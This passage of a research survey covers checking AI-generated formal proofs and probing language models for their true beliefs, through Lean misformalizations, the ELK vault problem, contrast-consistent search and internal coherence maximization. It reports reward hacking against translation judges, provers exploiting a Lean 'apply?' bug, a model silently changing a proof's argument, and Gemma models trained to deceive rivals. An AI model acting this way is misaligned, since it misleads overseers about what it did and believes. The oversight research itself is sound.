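One can choose n = 1 and b = a + 1, with a greater than ε. Since log 1 = 0, the second condition only requires a + b > 1. The first requires a! · (a + 1)! to divide (2a)!, which it always does. For example, if a is 3, then 3! · 4! = 144 and 6! = 720 = 5 × 144.

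The corrected version also requires a + b < n + C′ log n for any chosen C′ greater than C. This rules out n = 1, because a + b would have to be both more and less than 1. *Formal Conjectures* classifies the error as a mistake in the source, not in the translation. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle then solved a version with a logarithmic gap, and that mathematicians regard this as the first Erdős problem that AI fully resolved on its own.

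### How often formal statements are wrong

MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition-style problems, was a standard test of AI provers for years. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of its formal statements. Many of the formal versions were also easier than the original problems.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for common mistakes and ran them on 13 released versions of five benchmarks. The programs produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, they also proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that a theorem's assumptions contradicted each other. These numbers are not error rates, because many of the versions overlap. Half of the 398 cases were axioms, all in one benchmark, that let a prover assume what it should have proved.

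*Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 misformalizations that its contributors have fixed. Of these, 252 arose in translating the informal text and 39 from errors or unstated conventions in the text itself. One faulty definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x + 1. But it also required the coefficients of powers that don't occur in the polynomial to be odd. Those coefficients are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true.

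An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements from the same collection, none of them open problems, found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from what was intended but were no easier to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker. A prover could have received credit for a result it hadn't achieved only on the three weaker statements.

Careful experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main results of 50 recent papers by hand. They reviewed every statement, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound for a number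 that is always positive, but the bound contains the logarithm of a quantity that can equal 1, which makes the bound zero.

### Proofs that reveal a bad statement

Provers can help find these errors. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs AI systems that try to prove or disprove its statements, and reports that the results mostly expose misformalizations. This is partly a selection effect. Suppose 3% of the statements in a collection of open problems are easy by mistake, and a prover solves half of these but only 1% of the others. About 60% of its proofs would then be of statements that nobody intended.

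Misformalized statements can be much rarer when the problems are chosen carefully. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an earlier project in which the system AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 conjectures about integer sequences, and human reviewers found no misformalizations in any of them. But Gemini had first selected 500 suitable problems from 2,649, which may have removed some bad statements. *OEIS Open* says that some of the conjectures in its own collection are probably misformalized.

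Some misstatements need only a small repair. *h1* (2026) reports that its prover solved two graph theory conjectures after the researchers corrected the statements. One statement had used a quantity computed from a graph G instead of from G's complement, which connects exactly the pairs of points that G doesn't.

### Automatic translation and its judges

People can't translate all of mathematics into Lean by hand, so researchers train models to do it. Lean can check that a translation is well formed, but another model usually has to judge whether it means the same as the original. *FormaRL* (2025) uses such a judge to reward a translator during training, and warns that the judge's mistakes could lead to reward hacking, in which the translator learns to produce incorrect translations that the judge accepts.

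The researchers tested the judge on translations that a language model had deliberately made wrong. When a translator gets eight attempts, it needs only one to slip through. The chance of rejecting all eight wrong translations was about 52% for miniF2F and 16% for ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. If each attempt had the same independent chance s of rejection, the ProofNet figure would mean that

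s⁸ = 0.1625, so s ≈ 0.80

A judge that catches four out of five wrong translations would therefore let at least one through in most groups of eight.

Stronger models also struggled with this task. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six types of error in 92 problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Such warnings can still save time for experts who review every one, but they would be a poor source of reward.

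The labels that researchers use to test the judges can also be wrong. For *ReForm* (2025), two experts independently compared each formal statement in miniF2F and ProofNet with the statement it was meant to formalize. *Fyan* (2026) used 300 of these pairs to compare a direct judge with one that first breaks both statements into parts. By the original labels, only the direct judge was right on 45 pairs, and only the other judge was right on 22. After the labels were checked and corrected, the counts were 24 and 43, which reversed the ranking.

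### Whether provers exploit the errors

Some trained provers have benefited from flaws in the software around the kernel. In older versions of Lean, a bug in a search command called "apply?" could make an unfinished proof appear complete. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such cases among the proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning. The kernel never checked these theorems, so the cases differ from machine-checked proofs of the wrong statement. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and stricter checking programs now exist.

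A proof of a misstated problem can be valid but empty. One problem in an earlier version of the benchmark CombiBench assumed that a word repeats after N letters and not after any smaller number. The smaller numbers included 0, and every word trivially repeats after 0 letters. No word could meet the assumption, so any conclusion followed from it.

Errors in formal statements don't necessarily raise provers' scores overall. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. But correcting weakened statements in ProofNet lowered the provers' scores.

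A prover that is given a fixed statement cannot choose an easier one, so proving a misformalized theorem is not a sign that it has learned to cheat. The risk is greater if the same system also writes the statement and is rewarded when Lean accepts its proof. Translations that are easier to prove would then earn more reward, and training could change what the formal statement means, much as it changes what "red light" means in the driving model.

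### The Navier–Stokes proof

One safeguard is to use a statement that other people wrote before the proof existed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement came from its collection, with only technical changes, such as to notation.

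The official prize problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that its system proved statements C and D, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people understand the problem to be about fluids without such a force. As with problem 124, Lean verified one version of a question that people refer to by a single name. But the official text had stated the difference since 2000, so anyone could see which version OpenAI had proved.

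OpenAI also published a written proof, which the Lean proof does not certify. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two differ. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

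They also gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model corrected the error without saying so and returned a valid proof. A person who trusted the original text would believe a true theorem for a false reason. This is closer to an unfaithful explanation than to a misgrounded concept, because the text describes a different argument from the one Lean checked.

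### Definitions that people can read

Misformalized theorems resemble reasoning shortcuts because every check passes while a symbol means something unintended. The main difference is that the error is in a short Lean definition that stays the same while the prover works, whereas the driving model's concepts get their meaning from training and are spread across a network's weights. A mathematician only had to notice that the powers started at 1 to see what Aristotle had proved.

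People can also test a definition on cases where they know the answer, which serves much the same purpose as concept labels. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 small test statements, many of which check definitions in this way. Trying to prove that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of such polynomials. When two people define the same concept independently, Lean can check a proof that their definitions agree in every case, not just those they thought to test.

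Formal statements get harder to check by reading as their definitions build on one another. Browning and colleagues judged that 30 of the 207 papers they considered had main theorems whose definitions would take a major research project to formalize. AI systems could write these definitions much faster, but Browning and colleagues say each would still need careful review. The 11 errors in their own work were missed by expert reviewers, although people could confirm and fix them once a model had pointed them out.

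Outside mathematics, there may be no readable definition to check. A prime number takes one line to define, but nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. A proof about the driving model therefore has to rely on the network's own "pedestrian" output.

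## Searching a model for its beliefs by consistency alone

When nobody can judge a model's answers or write down the definitions that a proof would need, an overseer might search the model's internal state for information about the truth. A network that predicts events accurately probably represents some of their causes. But it is hard to identify which part of the internal state tracks the truth without known answers to check it against.

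### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues illustrate their camera-tampering problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. Their report came from the Alignment Research Center, which was looking for training methods that would work even in the worst case.

An AI operates the vault's machinery. One part of it, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI chooses action sequences whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some may end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a screen in front of the camera.

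The researchers add a reporter to find out whether the predictor's forecast includes any tampering. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to answer confidently.

Two different reporters do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

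| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" | Yes |
| An obvious theft | Empty pedestal | "It's gone" | "It's gone" | Yes |
| A theft hidden by tampering | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" | No |

The training data doesn't identify the intended reporter, just as two sums didn't identify the intended reading of the digits. More sums solved that problem, but separating the reporters would take a theft that no person can detect, so nobody can supply the right label. If people label such a theft anyway, they will write that the diamond is there, and training will favor the human simulator.

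Unlike a driving network that treats pedestrians and red lights as one concept, the predictor may have a sound concept of the diamond and be wrong only in its report. The effect is the same for an overseer who reads the reports, because the predictor reports "the diamond is there" whenever a person would believe it, whether or not it is true.

Christiano and colleagues also consider a harder case, where the predictor has no concept that resembles a diamond. It might represent the world through abstractions that people lack, or through a mess of computations that nobody would recognize as abstractions. A correct translation might still exist, but it could be very complicated.

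### Trying to separate the reporters

The report works like a game in which one researcher proposes a training method and another looks for any plausible situation where it would produce a bad reporter.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred flaws, answers correctly, even though it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

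Another proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor. The penalty therefore favors the translator if the predictor is simple. But if the predictor represents the world atom by atom, counting the people in a room may take a more complicated procedure than imitating a person who looks at the footage.

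The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer to a real diamond and a convincing fake. A bad reporter could still earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

Researchers could also compare answers across many inputs. If two plans are almost identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a human simulator will report tampering only in that one, which looks suspicious. But a more sophisticated bad reporter could give whatever answers look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues suspect such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. They call this argument far from watertight, because looking consistent might take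 much more computation than answering honestly.

These counterexamples only have to be possible, so they are weak evidence of how often the methods would fail in practice. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* studies the problem with experiments on existing models. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has a logical structure that few other features of a model are likely to share, so searching for that structure might reveal it.

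Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with questions that have two possible answers. For "Are cats mammals?", the researchers give a language model one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". Exactly one text in each pair is true. They record the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, for each text.

The two texts also differ in their last word, which is easier to detect than truth. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A probe then turns the adjusted activations, φ, into a probability that the text is true:

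p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training adjusts θ and b to minimize the average, over all pairs, of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The bracketed term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to every text, so the other term, the confidence loss, penalizes hedging. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if they are 1 and 0, it is zero.

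The formula doesn't distinguish true from false, because a probe that gives 0 to every true text and 1 to every false one also has a loss of zero. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, which requires some knowledge of the answers. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the right interpretation without labels, presumably because "A and B" is true only if both parts are.

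Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate, after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels was 83.7% accurate. In one model, UnifiedQA, adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS could therefore find information that was missing from the model's output, although Burns and colleagues didn't test any model that was actively deceiving people.

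### Every labeling passes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that negation doesn't single out truth. Let h be any function that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. It could be the correct answer, the result of a coin toss, or whether the question contains the letter k. Now take a probe with

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

Its consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the best possible score, and its answers are exactly h.

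Consider three questions, "Are cats mammals?", "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" and "Is grass green?" There are 2³ = 8 ways to answer them:

| Cats | Sum | Grass | Answers correct | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |

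The driving rule excluded 229 of the 256 possible maps, but negation excludes none of these labelings because it compares each text only with its own opposite.

The actual method allows slightly fewer labelings. It first subtracts the averages, which gives the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts the same average value of θ · φ + b, so a probe can't score every "Yes" text high and every "No" text low. This rules out answering "yes" to everything or "no" to everything, which leaves 6 of the 8 labelings. A probe this simple also can't produce every labeling of a very large set of questions.

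A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe gives a pair the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Subtracting each from one gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The confidence loss does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula looks for probabilities near 0 and ignores those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by using

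min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

which is 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, one can reverse the answers to any selection of questions without changing the total loss.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that these theorems show only that such probes exist. The theorems, like the counting theorem for the driving model, don't predict which solution training will find.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

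Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice on three models that are now several years old, including DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They compared CCS with two standard methods that don't use negation in their objective. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between paired texts vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two groups. The researchers ran each method with 50 random seeds.

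In one experiment, the task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers ended the prompt with the word "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, the methods identified the sentiment well without these words, but with them, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means instead sorted the reviews largely by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

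A probe that relies on "Banana" can pass a test based on negation, even though the word appears in both texts of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that this is possible because a model may also represent combinations of features. One such combination is present when a text contains "positive" and "Banana", or "negative" and "Shed". For a Banana review, only the text ending in "positive" has it, and for a Shed review, only the text ending in "negative" does. A probe for this combination gives opposite answers for the two texts in every pair, so it passes the test perfectly, while in effect calling every Banana review positive and every Shed review negative.

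In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative, and then asked what the model thought. Most probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A version of the T5 model fine-tuned to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

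A probe that reports what Alice believes would be a simple human simulator. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may detect only whether the last word matches the word in Alice's opinion, in which case it needn't represent anyone's beliefs.

In a third experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice answered questions about the topic of a text but always avoided the answer "company", because she was an anti-capitalist. The prompt didn't include her opinion of the new text. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given when the text was about a company, but did fairly well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers. This result is less secure than the others because Laurito and colleagues found high accuracy throughout when they tried to reproduce it on three other models.

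Farquhar and colleagues report that a probe trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments. The models' activations contained the right answers, but the unsupervised methods often found something else.

### Whether truth is prominent enough

A defender of the method could accept the theorems but argue that truth is usually prominent enough for a search to find it anyway. Burns and colleagues had some evidence for this. CCS often worked with very few pairs of texts, sometimes only one. A method that took the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired texts reached 70.1% accuracy, almost the same as CCS's 71.2%.

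This supports the idea that truth is salient but also suggests that negation contributes little. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested this by training probes on Llama-2-7B with only one of the two loss terms.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
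| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

A probe can only be confident if it finds a direction in which the activations are far from zero, which pushes it towards the most salient features. The consistency term, by contrast, is easy to satisfy with a direction in which the activations barely vary, because every text then gets a probability close to 0.5 and the two probabilities add up to about one whatever the texts say.

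Schouten and Bloem therefore propose measuring consistency relative to variation. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the values of two paired texts along some direction. Perfect consistency means that a⁺ + a⁻ = 0, but this is informative only if a⁺ and a⁻ are large in magnitude. They therefore look for the direction where the sums are smallest relative to the size of the values, which is a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution. The method is about as accurate as CCS and doesn't depend on a random starting point.

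Their results also show that the success of CCS depends heavily on the choice of texts. On some datasets, its accuracy varied widely between runs, and Schouten and Bloem found that the paired texts in these datasets didn't isolate a single feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS requires datasets with clear positive and negative cases. Truth may be the most prominent difference between two texts partly because a researcher wrote them to differ in little else.

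Salience is a reason to expect the right answer, much as pretraining is a reason to expect that "red light" means red light. That reason is weakest in a situation like the vault, where what people would believe may be as prominent as what is true. Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few features that resemble truth, so people could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. All these beliefs can obey negation, just as someone who is sure the diamond is there is also sure that it isn't gone.

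More recent tests support the same conclusion. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that all the methods it examined became less accurate when another feature was highly salient.

### Removing distractions first

Laurito and colleagues developed a fix called cluster normalization. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair. One text is true and the other false, so truth should roughly cancel out, while "Banana" remains because it appears in both. An algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, which should separate the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews.

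Within each group, the researchers subtract the average of the "positive" texts from each "positive" text, and do the same for the "negative" texts. In a group that contains only Banana reviews, the combination of "positive" and "Banana" is present in every "positive" text, so the subtraction removes it. They then train the probe as before. On the model Mistral-7B, this gave the following accuracies:

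| Distraction | Method | Ordinary version | With clusters | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Direction of greatest variation | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Direction of greatest variation | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The improvement is large in three of the four rows. But Alice's opinion distracted the probes less here than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Most of the ordinary CCS probes failed to find the sentiment, though only a few had learned her opinion instead. On other models, her opinion often distracted the probes, but still less than in the earlier study.

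The repair works only if the distraction is the same in both texts of a pair. But whether a person would believe a text changes between the two texts in the same way as truth does. It would cancel out in the average, so the normalization would probably leave it in place along with truth.

Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. In one test, telling the model that a careful Professor Smith was answering the questions raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 76% without the repair, and from 65% to 76% with it. If the probes had been detecting a fixed store of knowledge, this change to the prompt should have made little difference.

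### What true sentences leave open

Even a perfect list of true sentences may not determine what the words in them refer to. *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an example the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to argue this. He defined two categories, cats* and mats*. In the actual world, cats* are cherries and mats* are trees. In other possible worlds, the terms can refer to different things, chosen so that "a cat* is on a mat*" is true exactly when "a cat is on a mat" is true. So we can take "cat" to mean cat* and "mat" to mean mat* without changing whether the sentence is true in any possible world.

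The same trick works for a whole language. Let π be a permutation, which pairs every object with some object, using each exactly once. Suppose a name that used to refer to a now refers to π(a), and a word that used to apply to the things in a set F now applies to their counterparts, π(F). Then

a ∈ F if and only if π(a) ∈ π(F)

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so do the sentences built from them. This is closer to the driving model than to the theorem about probes. When the driving network swaps pedestrians and red lights, every action stays correct. A probe with an arbitrary labeling gets the answers themselves wrong, and only their consistency survives.

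An obvious response is to add a requirement, for example that "cat" must refer to the animals that cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory", another sentence whose words one can reinterpret. The philosophers Michael Devitt and David Lewis answered that interpreting the sentence so that it comes out true does not meet the requirement. If "cat" has to have the right connection to cats, it must really have that connection, however anyone interprets the sentence.

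The encyclopedia reports that most philosophers seem to side with Lewis, although some still defend more sophisticated versions of Putnam's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Putnam eventually rejected the broader argument that includes the permutation example.

According to van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), Lewis's own solution is that some classes of things, such as cats, are natural, while others, such as cats*, are arbitrary. This resembles the hope that truth is salient, since it favors one candidate over others that fit equally well. Preferring natural classes would help against coin tosses and Bananas, but less against the human simulator, because what people believe is also a fairly natural category.

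Connecting a model's concepts to the world constrains them more than consistency alone does. For the driving network, labeled images provide this connection, because they let its concept of "red light" be checked against the street.

### Cases where truth and its rival disagree

For a probe, the corresponding evidence is a set of labeled cases where truth and competing concepts give different answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much these cases matter, even for probes trained on correct labels.

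In Jayabahu's experiment, a prompt tells a language model that a setting is 0 or 1. The model should give the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

Jayabahu scored the probes by the chance that they rank a random case of 1 above a random case of 0. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards. In conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so for any probe

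score for the prescribed answer = 1 − score for the truth

The main test used versions of Gemma-2-9B trained by reinforcement learning until they deceived rivals every time. Probes trained only on conversations with allies averaged 0.006 for the truth when tested on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still there. The low score alone therefore does not show that the models had learned to hide the truth from the probe.

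The probes trained on both kinds also had about twice as many examples, which may have contributed to the improvement. A comparison of two probes on Llama-3.1-8B avoids this complication. Each was trained on conversations with allies under a different system prompt, and both classified new conversations with allies perfectly. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 for the truth and the other 0.986. A probe's success where the two interpretations agree therefore did not show how it would behave where they differ.

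Probes did better on two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer every time, whatever the true value. Probes trained on these models' conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth in conversations with rivals, although the labels fit the truth no better than the prescribed answer.

The experiment is much easier than the vault, because the researcher knows the true value in every conversation and can label the deceptive ones. The prompt also states the value, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to infer the value, but none of the models reliably deceived rivals in it. The experiment therefore leaves untested whether a probe trained on labels from cases that people understand would find the truth in cases that they don't.

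## Training a language model on its own most coherent labels

Consistency can also supply labels for training the model itself, not just a probe. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), developed by Wen and colleagues, searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fit together best according to a pretrained model, then trains the model on them. Nobody has to know the right answers, so the method might work even on questions that no person can judge.

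Contrast-consistent search compares each text only with its opposite, so almost any labeling passes its test. ICM also requires the labels of different questions to fit one another.

### How the search works

ICM shows the pretrained model every example in a set D except one, along with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the label of the remaining example. Repeating this for each example and adding up the logarithms gives the set's mutual predictability:

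P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. ICM also counts the contradictions between pairs of labels, I(D). For instance, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right. The score of the whole set is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where the weight α starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. Two are that lying is more harmless than honesty, and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same comparison between hacking a program's tests and writing correct code. Exactly one claim in each pair should be true. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless satisfies this rule, but so does labeling lying and test hacking as more harmless.

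Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 in the sensible labeling and 0.6 in the reversed one. The mutual predictabilities are then 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42 and 4 × log 0.6 = −2.04, so the sensible labeling scores higher. The difference comes from the model's existing concept of harmlessness.

Labeling all four claims true might be even more predictable. If each label had a probability of 0.95, this labeling would score about −10 before the penalty for contradictions and −14 after it, because the formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs twice. That is still higher than the sensible labeling's score of −21. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

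The search starts with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradiction by trying every consistent pair of labels and keeping the best. The new label stays if the score rises, and if the score falls by d, it stays with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually declines. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step, but only about 2% after 1,000 steps. The search can therefore recover from early mistakes. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately.

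### Results without human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. The model had to judge solutions to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guess which of two blog posts a man had written. For comparison, they trained models on each benchmark's correct labels or, for Alpaca, on labels from individual people.

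| Task | ICM | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not reported |

The gender task gives some evidence that ICM can find more than human opinion. People guessed correctly only 60% of the time, so a model that had learned to predict their guesses should have scored about 60%.

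The researchers also used a faster version of ICM to train a reward model, which scores responses, from the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. They used this reward model to train an assistant. A different reward model rated the assistant about as highly on average as one trained with the help of production-grade human labels. The ICM-trained assistant was better at chat and safety but worse at math and code. When the researchers tested the two Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained with human labels was more accurate on average.

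ICM did no better than guessing on a task that Wen and colleagues had designed to be impossible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and that poem was always the right answer. The instructions asked only which poem was better.

The labels the researchers wanted were perfectly consistent, and anyone who noticed the pattern could have predicted each one from the others. But a pretrained model doesn't associate good poetry with the sun. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM cannot elicit a concept unless it is already salient in the model. They add that people still need to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

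### How much simpler methods achieve

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM matter. They measured how much of the gap between an untrained model and one given correct labels each method closed:

share of gap = (method − untrained) / (correct labels − untrained)

For example, if the model scores 50% before training and 80% after training on correct labels, a method that reaches 74% closes 80% of the gap.

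| Source of labels | Share of gap, prompting | Share of gap, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions repaired | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, and these labels then go into the prompt for the next batch. Neither method calculates mutual predictability, although bootstrapping may increase it indirectly.

Random labels contain no information about which claims are true. They can help only by making the task and its format clear, so that the model uses a concept it already has. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labeled example came within one point of the accuracy of a prompt with correct labels.

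Shrivastava and colleagues also say that the consistency rule in the original TruthfulQA experiment used the correct answers, because it required the model to give two responses the same label whenever the benchmark did. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the model had to label all four true or all four false. A model that recognized one wrong answer would then label the other three correctly too. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately without any consistency rule, so this leak probably explains only part of their result.

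When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Someone with the correct answers could have stopped the search before the drop, but the method is meant for cases where nobody has them.

Training on correct labels also benefited more from extra data. When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale.

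### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical explanation of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of labels as

χ = log₂ p(y₁) + log₂ p(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

By the chain rule of probability, this is the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to all the labels together. ICM's score is closely related, but it conditions each label on all the others, not just the earlier ones.

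If an intended labeling and a rival both obey the logical rules, maximizing coherence selects whichever was more probable from the start. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point, that the supervision is already in the pretrained model.

The most coherent set of answers may not contain the most likely answer to each question. In their example, there is a 30% probability that a person uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more likely than mayonnaise, at 35%, but the probability of the two together is only 17.5%. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers. Similarly, labels that follow one pattern through a whole dataset can be the most coherent set even if the model would have answered many of the questions differently one at a time.

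Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a method that combines coherence with N correct labels, chosen at random. If χ* is the coherence of the true labeling, then with probability 1 − δ its accuracy is at least

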